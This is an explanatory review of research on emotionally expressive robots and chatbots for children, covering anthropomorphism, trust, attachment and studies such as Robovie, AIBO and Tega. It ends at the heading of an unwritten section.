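# Emotionally expressive robots and virtual characters for children: what research shows about anthropomorphism, trust, attachment and risk

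## What are affective social agents, and how do they show emotion to children?

Affective social agents are robots, toys and on-screen or chat-based characters that display emotion, respond to a user's emotion, or both. Children meet them in schools, hospitals and therapy rooms, and now also at home, in soft toys and phone apps. The agents are built using affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named in the 1990s. Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". She proposed giving computers the ability to recognise emotions, to express them and in some cases to "have" them (her quotation marks). A product can recognise or express emotion without doing the other, and it doesn't need to feel anything to do either. For example, a doll that giggles when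 a child squeezes it only expresses emotion, and software that flags a bored pupil for a teacher only recognises it.

Picard also argued that showing emotion matters because it affects how others respond. In her example, a person kept waiting for an important appointment may lash out if a colleague strolls in very late looking carefree, but the anger can turn into relief and forgiveness if she arrives just as late looking harried and apologetic. Designers of children's robots want this sort of effect when they work on emotional expressiveness, meaning how much emotion an agent displays and through which channels (face, body, voice, words).

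### The kinds of agent

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or facial expression. The robot researchers have used most with children is NAO, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall. Its plastic face does not move, so it shows emotion with its arms, posture and the coloured lights around its eyes. QTRobot, a tabletop humanoid, has a screen for a face and can smile or cry on it. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) lists emotional expression among the human characteristics that make a robot social, so in this literature "social robot" and "affective robot" refer to nearly the same machines.

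A virtual character has no physical body and appears to a child on a screen or only as voice or text. One on-screen example is Elinor, the heroine of a science programme on the American public broadcaster PBS. Ying Xu, Mark Warschauer and their colleagues made a version of Elinor that asks children questions and responds to their answers. *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review by the Digital Wellness Lab, reports that children responded to 92.8% of the questions in a usability study. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are virtual characters that have no picture and display little emotion, but they are common. In a 2020 survey of American homes by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 41% had a smart speaker, and a quarter of children up to age eight used one at least sometimes, mostly to play music or fool around with it.

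Two newer kinds of agent run on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, which compose replies to whatever a person types or says. An AI toy is a physical toy that talks using one of these models. One example is Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or adopted for friendship, emotional support or romance. Replika, which each user names and shapes through long chats, was designed for this purpose. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts as a companion when a teenager uses it as a confidant.

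*Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) reviewed 86 studies of children with humanlike robots. Physical robots tended to engage and please children more than on-screen versions did, except in some tasks that demanded concentration. Children did not trust the physical robots more, though only two studies addressed this.

### How an agent turns a frown into a reply

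A complete agent works in a loop. It senses a cue from the child, assigns an emotional state, chooses a response and expresses it. The child's reaction is the next cue. For example, the first cue might be a seven-year-old getting three sums wrong in a row while working with a robot.

Software uses images from the robot's camera to measure the position of the child's brows and mouth corners, the tilt of the head, and the slump of the shoulders. A microphone may add the pitch and loudness of the child's voice, and the system logs response times to detect when the child starts taking longer to answer. Some laboratories also put a sensor on the child's wrist to record heart rate or sweat.

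The software then has to turn these measurements into an emotional state. Often it scores each label on a short list (usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust and neutral) and picks the one with the highest score, in this case "sad". Other programs compute a position on two scales, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how stirred up the person is). If both scales run from −1 to +1, sadness might be near −0.6 on valence and −0.4 on arousal, while anger might have the same valence but an arousal near +0.7. Scales can also record gradual changes that are too small to change a label, such as a child growing more bored over ten minutes.

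The robot's response may come from a rule that a programmer wrote ("if sad for five seconds, encourage the child and offer an easier sum"), from a trained model, or from a therapist who is watching. The robot leans towards the child, changes the colour of its eyes and says that the sum was tricky. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) uses the term "empathic agents" for robots that detect a child's emotion and adapt their feedback to it. The robot does not need to feel anything to do this. "Sad" is a value in a program's memory, and if that value is wrong, for example because the child was squinting into the sun, the robot still comforts the child in the same way.

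### What children's robots do in practice

Many robots in published studies run only part of this loop. In *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction*, Cano, Vásconez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 studies from 2014 to mid-2026 in which children used a physical robot. They counted the channels researchers used to read a child's emotion or engagement, and the channels the robot used to show emotion.

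| Channel | Read from the child | Used by the robot to show emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture, posture, body movement | 72 studies (68.6%) | 82 studies (78.1%) |
| Face (for robots, also lights and screens) | 68 studies (64.8%) | 65 studies (61.9%) |
| Voice and speech | 23 studies (21.9%) | 53 studies (50.5%) |
| Touch | 9 studies (8.6%) | 11 studies (10.5%) |

Robots probably expressed emotion through the body more often than the face partly because 29 of the studies used NAO, which cannot smile. The third row shows a more surprising gap: robots expressed emotion through speech in half of the studies, but fewer than a quarter used the child's own voice.

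These counts record which channels a robot had and don't measure whether children understood the message. Cano and colleagues point out that associating blue with sadness and red with anger may depend on a child's age and culture. They also had the impression that scripted displays were common and that displays adapted to the child in real time were rarer, but they did not code each study for this, so there is no percentage.

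The research focuses heavily on autism, the subject of 72 of the 105 studies, and on reading emotion from camera images. These fit together poorly because autistic children may show emotion through mixtures of gaze, movement and voice that do not match the facial expressions developers use to train recognition software. Some developers also train it on adults. Only 18 studies used heart rate or other bodily signals, which could serve as a check. Camera-based robots may therefore be least accurate with the children researchers most often test them with.

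The reviews of closeness and trust by van Straten and colleagues and by Stower and colleagues left out studies of autistic children. They therefore describe mainly how children without autism relate to robots, while the best count of how robots show emotion covers mainly work with autistic children. None of these reviews covers chatbots.

### Script, hidden operator or language model

A scripted robot performs lines and gestures that a programmer fixed in advance. Every child gets the same treatment, which makes comparisons cleaner, but the robot can't answer questions the programmer didn't anticipate, such as whether it has a mother. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls an agent that appears to act by itself. In *How Neurotypical and Autistic Children Interact Nonverbally with Anthropomorphic Agents* (2026), for example, a single operator controlled a virtual character while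 14 children from a camp for ages 7 to 12 played with it however they liked. An agent that runs on a language model generates its replies during the conversation, without a script or an operator.

Much of what researchers know comes from studies in which a hidden human operator controlled the robot. In the review by van Straten and colleagues, 53 of the 86 studies relied wholly or partly on an operator, and only 24 used a fully autonomous robot. Cano and colleagues identified human control in only 14 of their 105 studies, but they did not systematically record how autonomous each robot was, so the lower figure does not prove that researchers have stopped using operators. Most robots used in therapy for neurodivergent children still depend on operators, despite the cost and time involved, according to *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025).

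Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues (2024), in *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction*, object that a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person operates the robot, ends up being about children and the adult behind the robot. The objection has force because the operator supplies responsiveness, which is among the features that van Straten and colleagues could tie most clearly to closeness and trust. But they also report that when responsiveness stayed constant, how researchers controlled the robot made no difference to children's engagement or enjoyment. Together, these findings suggest that Wizard of Oz results apply to an automatic robot to the extent that it responds as aptly as a person would, which few robots could do until recently.

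Language models close only part of that gap, because the robot's other systems also have to work well. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes bringing the humanoid robot Pepper to a daycare centre in Lübeck. The researchers considered a language model for its speech and a related model for its vision. They put "yes" and "no" buttons on the robot's tablet because speech recognition so often fails with young children. Work on expression is also progressing, and *Emo-H2A* (2026) describes controlling a robot's face directly from a language model's internal states while the model produces its words.

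Few studies have tested such systems with children. Cano and colleagues found language models or other generative AI in 3 of 105 studies. A model's replies also differ from child to child and from day to day, so another laboratory could not repeat exactly the same treatment, and no operator screens out bad answers. If a scripted NAO robot did eight-year-olds no harm in a twenty-minute lesson, that would be weak evidence about a chatbot that a fourteen-year-old talks to in bed for two hours. Studies of older robots may also miss benefits that a more fluent agent would bring, because those robots may have been too clumsy to show them.

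### What researchers measure in children

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as thoughts, feelings or intentions to something nonhuman. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) use a model that separates thinking and perceiving, social feelings such as love, and bodily states such as hunger. Anthropomorphism can be partial, so a child may well believe that a robot can remember things but not that it can get hungry.

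Children's trust in an agent can be epistemic or social. Epistemic trust is being willing to believe what the agent says and learn from it. Social trust is being willing to rely on its goodwill, for instance by telling it a secret. A child can trust a calculator's answer to a sum but confide only in a teddy bear. Stower and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between competency trust and social trust, and link it to competence and warmth, two dimensions on which people judge one another. Many studies don't clearly separate the two kinds of trust. Some researchers ask children only whether they would trust the robot, so we can't tell how the children understood the question.

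Closeness is a child's feeling of liking and friendship towards an agent, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Attachment is a much stronger notion. The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed it to describe the lasting bond between infants and their caregivers, and four kinds of behaviour mark it. *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs*, a study that carries the idea over to another species, gives them as follows:

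- proximity maintenance: the child stays near the figure and resists separation;
- separation distress: the child is upset when separation happens anyway;
- secure base: the child explores more freely because the figure is there;
- safe haven: the child seeks the figure out for comfort when frightened or upset.

*Parent-Child Attachment* distinguishes attachment from sociability by whether a child seeks closeness when distressed. A child who adores a robot but runs to a parent after a fall is fond of the robot and attached to the parent. Emotional over-attachment is a separate idea. It means persistent reliance on an agent that harms the child's relationships, sleep, schooling or safety. A teenager could rely on a chatbot so much that they lose sleep, yet not show all four of Bowlby's markers of attachment.

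A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional bond with a media figure or character that cannot return it. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, when the figures were on television and could not answer. The Digital Wellness Lab describes a survey in which parents reported on their young children's favourite characters. The bond consisted of the comfort the character gave, the human qualities the child saw in it, and the child's belief that it could exist in real life. Researchers who study parasocial relationships call the comfort "attachment", using the word more loosely than Bowlby did. The definition of a parasocial relationship fits less well when an agent such as Elinor can reply to a child, even though it cannot like the child.

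Much of the early enthusiasm that researchers record is a novelty effect, which fades as children get used to a device. Rudenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Takayuki Kanda's group in which Japanese schoolchildren could play freely with an English-speaking robot for two weeks. Most had lost interest after the first week. Nearly half of the studies Rudenko and colleagues surveyed consisted of a single session of at most 25 minutes, which is too short to separate the robot's own appeal from its novelty.

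To compare two groups of children across studies with different questionnaires, reviewers often use Hedges' g. It is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and N is the total number of children. Suppose 20 children rate their closeness to an expressive robot at 4.0 on average, 20 others rate their closeness to a neutral robot at 3.6, and s is 0.8. The raw difference is half a standard deviation, and the correction reduces this by 2%, so g is 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the children with the expressive robot score above the other group's average. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

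A small study that finds no effect rules out very little. The median study in the review by van Straten and colleagues had 27 children. With that many children split into two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or larger.

### From three to seventeen

Rudenko and colleagues outline the stages of childhood using the theories of Erikson, Piaget, Vygotsky and Elkonin, and warn that children do not reach each stage at a fixed age. Between three and six, children tend to treat objects as alive, explain events by something like magic, and learn social roles by acting them out. A four-year-old who says a robot is sad may believe it or may be pretending, and it is hard to tell which from a questionnaire. Children this age are also only beginning to judge who is a reliable source of information. *Shall I Trust You?* cites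 an experiment in which four-year-olds preferred to trust someone who had been right before, but three-year-olds did not.

From six to twelve, children reason logically about concrete things, care about rules and achievement, and learn to make friends outside the family. Rudenko and colleagues describe a table-setting game with a robot that shows this change. Children aged four and five acted out their own version and paid little attention to what the robot said, while those aged nine and ten followed the rules and reacted to what it did. The Digital Wellness Lab puts a possible turning point at about seven, as children get better at telling fantasy from reality, but finds no clear cut-off. In the studies that van Straten and colleagues reviewed, anthropomorphism declined with age, but age had no consistent effect on closeness or trust, so a child who stops believing in a robot's feelings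 may still confide in it.

Teenagers can handle abstract ideas. They are working out who they are and turning from family towards friends, and for much of adolescence they weigh immediate gains and losses more heavily than distant ones. They are also harder to impress than younger children. In a study by Sofia Serholt and Wolmet Barendregt that Rudenko and colleagues discuss, thirteen-year-olds tried to socialise with a teaching robot that, unlike an AI companion, could not hold a conversation. When it didn't answer, they ended up ignoring it, while younger children went on believing that it understood them.

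Age and type of agent are hard to separate in this evidence. Children in middle childhood took part in 67 of the 86 robot studies that van Straten and colleagues collected, whereas talking soft toys appeal to younger children and AI companions to teenagers. Comparing robots with chatbots therefore often also means comparing eight-year-olds with fifteen-year-olds.

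## Do children believe that these agents have minds and feelings?

Few school-age children say outright that a robot is alive, but many say that it can think, can be sad or could be their friend. These answers are hard to interpret because children may be pretending, or may be saying yes because they think the adult wants them to. Much of the debate goes back to one experiment in which a robot pleaded not to be shut in a closet.

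### Robovie and the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, recruited 90 American children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot from a Japanese laboratory. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, said it had long been interested in coral and asked for help moving a ball that was in its way. It also won a minor argument with the experimenter about where a piece of coral came from. When alone with the child, it praised the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, then apologised for seeing colours badly. The two played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug.

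During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it was no longer needed and had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough guesses. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that this hurt its feelings, and at the closet door it said it was scared of being alone in the dark. The first experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

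| What the child said about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| I might go to it for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% | 55% |
| It was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
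| It should be paid for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| It should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |

Children thought that Robovie deserved a fair turn at a game, but most did not think it should be paid or allowed to vote, and only 14% said that a person could not own it. Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test of moral concern, which required a child to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did this all the time, and that it was wrong because it was unfair or harmful to Robovie. 31% of the children passed this test for Robovie, compared with 74% when they were asked about a person in the same position.

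The nine- and twelve-year-olds gave similar answers overall, but the fifteen-year-olds scored lower. The gap between the oldest group and the two younger groups combined was a Hedges' g of about 0.57 on a four-question scale of mental states and about 0.79 on the moral questions. Some of this gap may reflect more careful answers, because a conditional or undecided reply scored the same as a no. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the fifteen-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. More than half did answer yes about intelligence and friendship, but not about feelings. When the researchers grouped the children by similar answers, only 12 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds were in the two groups that scored high on both the mental and the social questions.

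A hidden person controlled Robovie over a wireless network, choosing when it said each line, partly so that it could do things no robot of the time could do by itself and partly so that every child got nearly the same session. Near the end of the interview, the experimenter mentioned another child who thought that somebody at a computer was in control, and 81% of the children said that this child was wrong. So most of them were judging what they took to be an independent machine.

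### Somewhere between a broom and a person

When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not". About half of the children objected to putting Robovie in a closet, while nearly all would have objected to putting a person there and none objected to putting a broom there.

Kahn and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they call highly speculative, that such robots belong to a new ontological category. Ontological categories are the broadest classes into which people sort what exists, such as living and non-living things. They compare the children to someone who sees an orange object and has to say whether it is red or yellow. Either answer is partly right, but the question doesn't offer orange as an option.

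A child who is unsure would also say "in between", so the hypothesis needs more support than that answer. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) lists five kinds of evidence that would support it. Children's judgements should cut across the old categories, and they should be sincere. Children should see robots as like people in function but not in structure. The judgements should persist as children grow up, and they should be more common among children raised with advanced robots than they were in earlier generations.

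The first of these has good support. In the studies that Severson and Carlson review, children as young as four rarely called a robot alive or gave it biological properties, but did credit it with thoughts and emotions. The third has some support, since seven- and eleven-year-olds said that a robot had a brain, though not quite a human one. The fourth looks doubtful given the fifteen-year-olds' answers about Robovie's feelings. Testing the fifth would require studies that follow children born in different years as they grow up. Most of the debate has been about whether children's answers are sincere.

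### Pretending, being polite and being led

The psychologist Herbert Clark argues that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play. An audience can grieve for King Lear without thinking the actor has lost a daughter. Children are even better at this than adults, and roughly two-thirds of those aged three to seven have an invisible companion, give a toy a personality or act out a character, according to research that Severson and Carlson cite.

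They doubt that children do the same with robots, because in pretend play the child decides what the doll is feeling, whereas a robot comes with its personality built in. But Batman's personality is also decided in advance, and they note that children know from about the age of four that fictional characters are not real. The argument therefore shows only that the child didn't invent the robot's feelings, not that she believes in them.

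Kahn and colleagues reply to Clark that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the experimenter sometimes challenged them. Their better evidence is an unpublished dissertation by Rachel Severson, who asked seven- and ten-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and other things, including a stuffed animal. Whenever a child said that one of them could feel, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed animal but not about Pleo. This is the most direct test of the idea that children are only pretending, and the results count against that idea, at least for children old enough to understand the question.

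Politeness is harder to rule out. More than half of the children did not correct Robovie about the shoes, and 37% of those said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. Children who were polite to a robot may well have been polite to the interviewer too. She was the same woman who had let Robovie win the argument about coral, so the children had reason to think she took the robot seriously.

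The experiment was also leading, because Robovie said it had feelings minutes before the interviewer asked children whether it did. Kahn and colleagues did not run a version in which Robovie went into the closet without protest, so nobody can tell how many of the 60% were repeating what they had heard. But the children did not say yes to everything. Only about a quarter of the twelve-year-olds said Robovie should vote, although "yes" was the generous answer to that question too. Leading questions and politeness may have inflated the figures in the table, but they don't easily explain why children granted the robot some things and refused it others.

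### What children say and what they do

One way around these problems is to observe children as well as interview them, and to give them something to compare the robot with. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues took this approach in *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, in which 80 children aged roughly three to six played with Sony's robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. In the interviews, the children reasoned about the two in much the same way. Two-thirds credited AIBO with mental states, and about as many credited the stuffed dog with them.

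The children behaved differently with the two. They were more often wary of AIBO and more often tried to get a response from it. They treated the stuffed dog more roughly and more often animated it themselves, as children do with any toy. At this age, then, a yes in an interview may mean very little, while a child who flinches from a robot or waits for it to answer clearly expects it to do something by itself. But a child could expect the same of a wind-up car, so this behaviour doesn't show that the child believes the robot has a mind or feelings.

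*What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which Gail Melson and her colleagues filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15 during 45 minutes with the robot dog AIBO and 45 minutes with a live Australian Shepherd. The children saw the real dog as more alive, and they prodded AIBO and picked it up as they would an object. Yet more than 80% spoke to it and gave it commands as often as they did to the real dog, and nearly half stroked its metal body at least once. Severson and Carlson report that in the interviews, 21% said that AIBO was alive, 74% that it could have feelings and 83% that it could be their friend.

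The children were no more willing to approve of hitting AIBO than of hitting the dog. Kahn and colleagues, some of whom worked on both experiments, interpret this kind of result cautiously because a child might also object to throwing away or destroying an expensive computer, so they asked about fairness and feelings in the Robovie interviews.

People can also treat a machine socially without believing that it is like a person. In experiments that Severson and Carlson describe, adults gave a computer tutor kinder feedback when the computer itself asked for it than when they filled in a paper form, yet the same people said that treating computers as human was inappropriate. A child who thanks a robot may be following a habit of conversation, so the thanks alone are poor evidence of what she believes about it.

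### Alexa, Roomba and Nao

Few children meet a robot like Robovie, and most know simpler machines. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, questioned 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot NAO. The children watched a video of about 20 seconds on each machine, then said whether it could, for example, feel pain, get scared or think. Each answer scored 0 (no), 1 (a little), 2 (a medium amount) or 3 (a lot).

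The researchers grouped answers that tended to go together into three clusters: experiences such as pain, hunger and fear; mental abilities such as thinking and telling good from bad; and whether it was acceptable to hit or yell at the machine. NAO averaged 0.83 on experiences and Roomba 0.35, both below "a little". On mental abilities, Alexa (1.06) scored close to NAO (1.19) and well above Roomba (0.66). Children apparently don't need to see a body or a face to believe that a machine can think, as long as it talks.

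All three machines scored nearly 2 on deserving decent treatment, even the vacuum cleaner, which supposedly feels almost nothing. The children's remarks suggest why. One ten-year-old opposed yelling because "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly", and another "because the robot will actually feel really sad". The score counts both answers as moral concern, but only the second is about the robot's feelings.

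Younger children gave higher scores throughout, which fits the decline in anthropomorphism with age that van Straten and colleagues found across earlier robot studies. Flanagan and colleagues warn that part of this may be a yes bias, young children's tendency to answer yes to yes-or-no questions. When they asked instead whether each machine was more like a person or more like a computer, children of every age leaned towards the computer, though less strongly for NAO. So a six-year-old who says that Alexa has feelings is usually not confusing Alexa with a person.

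### A chatbot at story time

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested a character that could hold an open conversation by itself, which none of these machines could do. The 23 children, aged five and six, made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A researcher read each reply before the software spoke it aloud. Only two of the children had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before, although most had used a smart speaker.

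Each child told stories in three sessions of up to ten minutes, one with Fluffo, one with a parent, and one with both. Afterwards the child answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, and the answers were scored from 0 to 5 in each area.

| Kind of ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving (seeing, hearing) | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling (happiness, sadness) | 3.57 | 4.86 |
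| Imagining (pretending, joking) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing (understanding, learning) | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Fluffo scored below the parent in every area but high in all of them, and highest on knowing. Some of these answers were reasonable, such as "it can hear me", because the system did take in what the child said and use it in the story. The answers about feelings are more informative but harder to interpret, because the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, and families had chatted with it about things like its favourite food. A child who said that Fluffo gets happy may have been talking about the panda in the story. The study also had no stuffed panda for comparison, so the scores could include the same generosity that preschoolers showed towards the stuffed dog.

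Children who believed more strongly that Fluffo had a mind did not talk to it more, nor were they more likely to prefer it as a partner. Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with a parent, and four chose the parent alone. Even so, they took conversational turns more than four times as often with the parent as with Fluffo.

During the stories, each child wore a cap that shone near-infrared light through the scalp to track oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. Eighteen children provided usable data. The main result was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people work out what someone else is thinking. Children who rated Fluffo higher on perceiving had more activity there when alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). When children were with only a parent, there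 was no link. Kim and colleagues suggest that children who think the chatbot can see and hear work harder to guess what it intends, and that a parent's explanations reduce this effort.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 18 children, the true correlation behind the 0.68 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The joint session always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. The researchers also measured each session against the child's average over all three, so a child who was above that average in one session had to be below it in another. The two correlations therefore partly reflect the same finding. An exploratory analysis linked activity in the Fluffo session to feeling scared, but the children rated their mood only once, at the end, and hardly any reported fear.

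A scan of this kind also cannot show that a child believes a chatbot has a mind. Greater activity in a region that helps people follow other minds could mean that the child is convinced, puzzled, or absorbed in a story. Readers work out what characters in novels are thinking without supposing that the characters exist. The brain data might eventually help to show how much effort it takes a young child to use a chatbot and whether a parent reduces that effort. Kim and colleagues still had to rely on the interview to find out what the child believes.

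### Growing up, and machines that really talk

Children's belief that machines have experiences seems to fade most with age. The decline that Flanagan and colleagues measured for NAO amounts to a drop from about 1.7 at age four to about zero at eleven. Children up to age nine also tended to say that a machine that hurt someone could have chosen not to, while older children increasingly thought that it had to follow its program. In research that Flanagan and colleagues cite, adults who see a picture of a humanoid robot credit it with perceiving and remembering, but not with feelings or bodily needs.

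Other views persist longer as children grow older. Seven in ten fifteen-year-olds still called Robovie intelligent. About half said they would go to it for comfort, the same share as among nine-year-olds. Among the children in Flanagan's study, disapproval of hitting or yelling at machines weakened with age but was still clear at eleven. Older children tended to see AIBO as less real, but the differences between age groups in what they attributed to it were not statistically significant.

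Age also matters less than these trends suggest, because children's answers depend so much on how they encounter the robot. Flanagan's eleven-year-olds watched a short video and credited NAO with almost no experiences. The twelve-year-olds who met Robovie played with the robot, which hugged them and then said that it was hurt, and 70% of them said that it had feelings. The studies also asked different questions, and Flanagan's included hunger and tickling. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that simply telling children that a robot has some kind of mind makes them rate it as more like themselves.

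Language models have not so far led children to believe that software is alive. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a "SmartBot" that wrote stories and made pictures on request, and 95% said it was not alive. They agreed much less about whether it had feelings or made its own decisions. However, the children only watched an adult type instructions and did not talk with the SmartBot themselves.

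In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of children interacting with these chatbots. One pattern they identified was a "dual consciousness" about the chatbots, similar to the mixed answers that children gave about AIBO and Robovie years earlier. They also concluded that coherent conversation is enough to prompt anthropomorphism even when the agent doesn't look human, which fits the high scores that children gave Alexa for thinking. The review draws on quotations and observations, so we can't tell from it how common these responses are. It also excluded scripted and human-operated agents, and neither Kim's team nor Langer's compared a fluent chatbot with a clumsy one.

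Therefore, no study has yet directly measured how much fluency adds. The older experiments suggest that it would somewhat strengthen children's beliefs that an agent thinks and feels, but would hardly affect whether they believe it is alive. In 2012, researchers needed a hidden operator and a rehearsed script to make a robot tell a child that its feelings were hurt, whereas a chatbot can now say this at any time in response to whatever the child has just said.

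## Does an agent's display of emotion change how children behave?

A child may believe a robot has feelings and still ignore them. To test whether a display of emotion changes children's behavior, researchers must vary only the emotion and keep the robot, the task and the words the same. Few experiments do this completely. In those that come close, children respond readily to a display that gives them useful information, and some smile more at a livelier robot, but their stated opinions of the robot hardly change.

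### A robot's view of a necklace

*Emotionally Expressive Robots* reports a pilot study in which Elisabetta Zibetti and her colleagues asked 22 children aged 6 to 11 at a Paris school to design a necklace with QTRobot, which an operator controlled. On each turn, the child chose a coloured bead and showed it to the robot. The robot reacted without speaking, showing happiness or sadness with its face (a smile or a frown), its body (raised arms, or lowered arms and a drooping, shaking head) or both. The child then threaded the bead or swapped it for another. Each child had 12 turns, two for each emotion shown in each of these three ways.

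| How the robot showed emotion | Robot happy, child kept the bead | Robot sad, child swapped the bead |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 40 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Body only | 39 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Face and body | 38 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Total | 117 of 132 | 124 of 132 |

Children went along with the robot in 241 of 264 turns (91%). The happy turns are weak evidence by themselves, because a child will usually keep a bead she has just chosen. The sad turns are stronger evidence, because going along with the robot meant giving up that choice. Children swapped beads 94% of the time when the robot looked sad and 11% of the time when it looked happy. If they had ignored the robot, the two rates would be about equal, and a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 22 children.

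It is less clear that the robot's emotion caused the children's behaviour. The study had no unemotional robot for comparison, such as one that showed a green light for a bead it accepted and a red light for one it rejected. The children were making the necklace together with the robot and got no other feedback from it, so they might have obeyed a red light just as often. The sad body display also included a head shake, which means "no" with or without sadness, though a frown alone worked equally well. Children sometimes go along with robots that show no emotion, even when the robots give wrong answers. Zibetti and her colleagues accept that the children may have acted out of sympathy, obedience or a wish to please a likeable partner, but they can't say which because they did not interview the children afterwards.

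The researchers had predicted that face and body together would influence children more than either alone, but the combination did no better (79 of 88 turns, against 81 of 88 for each alone). They suggest that QTRobot's body movements were too limited to add much, but this is a poor explanation because the body alone worked as well as the face. More likely, the task was too easy. The face or body alone already reached 92%, so adding the other could raise the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and a child who understood from the robot's face that it disliked the red bead would learn nothing more from its arms. A difference might appear with subtler emotions, or if pleasing the robot meant giving up more than a bead.

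### One story in two voices

*Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) made a cleaner comparison by varying only a robot's voice. Forty-five Boston-area children, aged five on average, listened to Tega, a furry red robot with a phone for a face, tell a picture-book story about a runaway frog. An actress recorded every line twice, once with lively intonation and once imitating a flat computer voice, and the researchers randomly assigned each child to one version. Afterwards, the children took a test on unusual words from the story and retold it to a puppet that had "slept" through it. Some retold it again four to six weeks later.

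| Measure | Expressive voice | Flat voice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target words recognised, out of 6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | No |
| Attention to the story, 0–100 | 82.4 | 83.0 | No |
| Engagement shown in the face, 0–100 | 24.5 | 16.6 | Yes |
| Surprise shown in the face, 0–100 | 8.3 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Length of first retelling, in words | 192 | 211 | No |
| Length of retelling weeks later | 169 | 125 | Yes |
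| Phrases echoing the robot, first retelling | 6.7 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Phrases echoing the robot, weeks later | 4.2 | 2.4 | Yes |

Children who heard the flat voice and those who heard the expressive one liked Tega about equally. Most children gave it the top rating, and most in both groups thought it would help them feel better if they were sad. Five-year-olds apparently don't need an expressive voice to like a robot or learn words from it. The groups differed in how much the children's faces moved during the story and how much of it they could tell later. Among the children who did both retellings, the flat group's stories shrank by about 40% from the first to the second, while the expressive group's stayed almost the same length.

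The later retellings come from only 29 children. The difference in length is large (Hedges' g of about 0.77), but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from almost zero to 1.5. Most of the significant results only just passed the usual threshold, and Kory Westlund and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, so one or two of those results are probably due to chance. However, the flat group happened to have twice as many native English speakers (12 against 6), and native speakers recognised more words and echoed more of the robot's phrases than children still learning English. This imbalance favoured the flat group, so the word test may have missed a benefit of the expressive voice.

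A later experiment, *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, tested whether it helped if a robot adapted its speech to the child's and told the child something about itself. The results partly matched those of the storytelling study, and the paper explains both by suggesting that the robot came across as more sensitive to the interaction. That is plausible for a robot that adapts its speech, but less so for Tega, because the actress had recorded the lively voice in advance and it responded to the child no more than the flat one did. Perhaps the lively voice made the suspense in the story easier to follow and remember, in which case a well-read audiobook might have the same effect.

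### Smiling back

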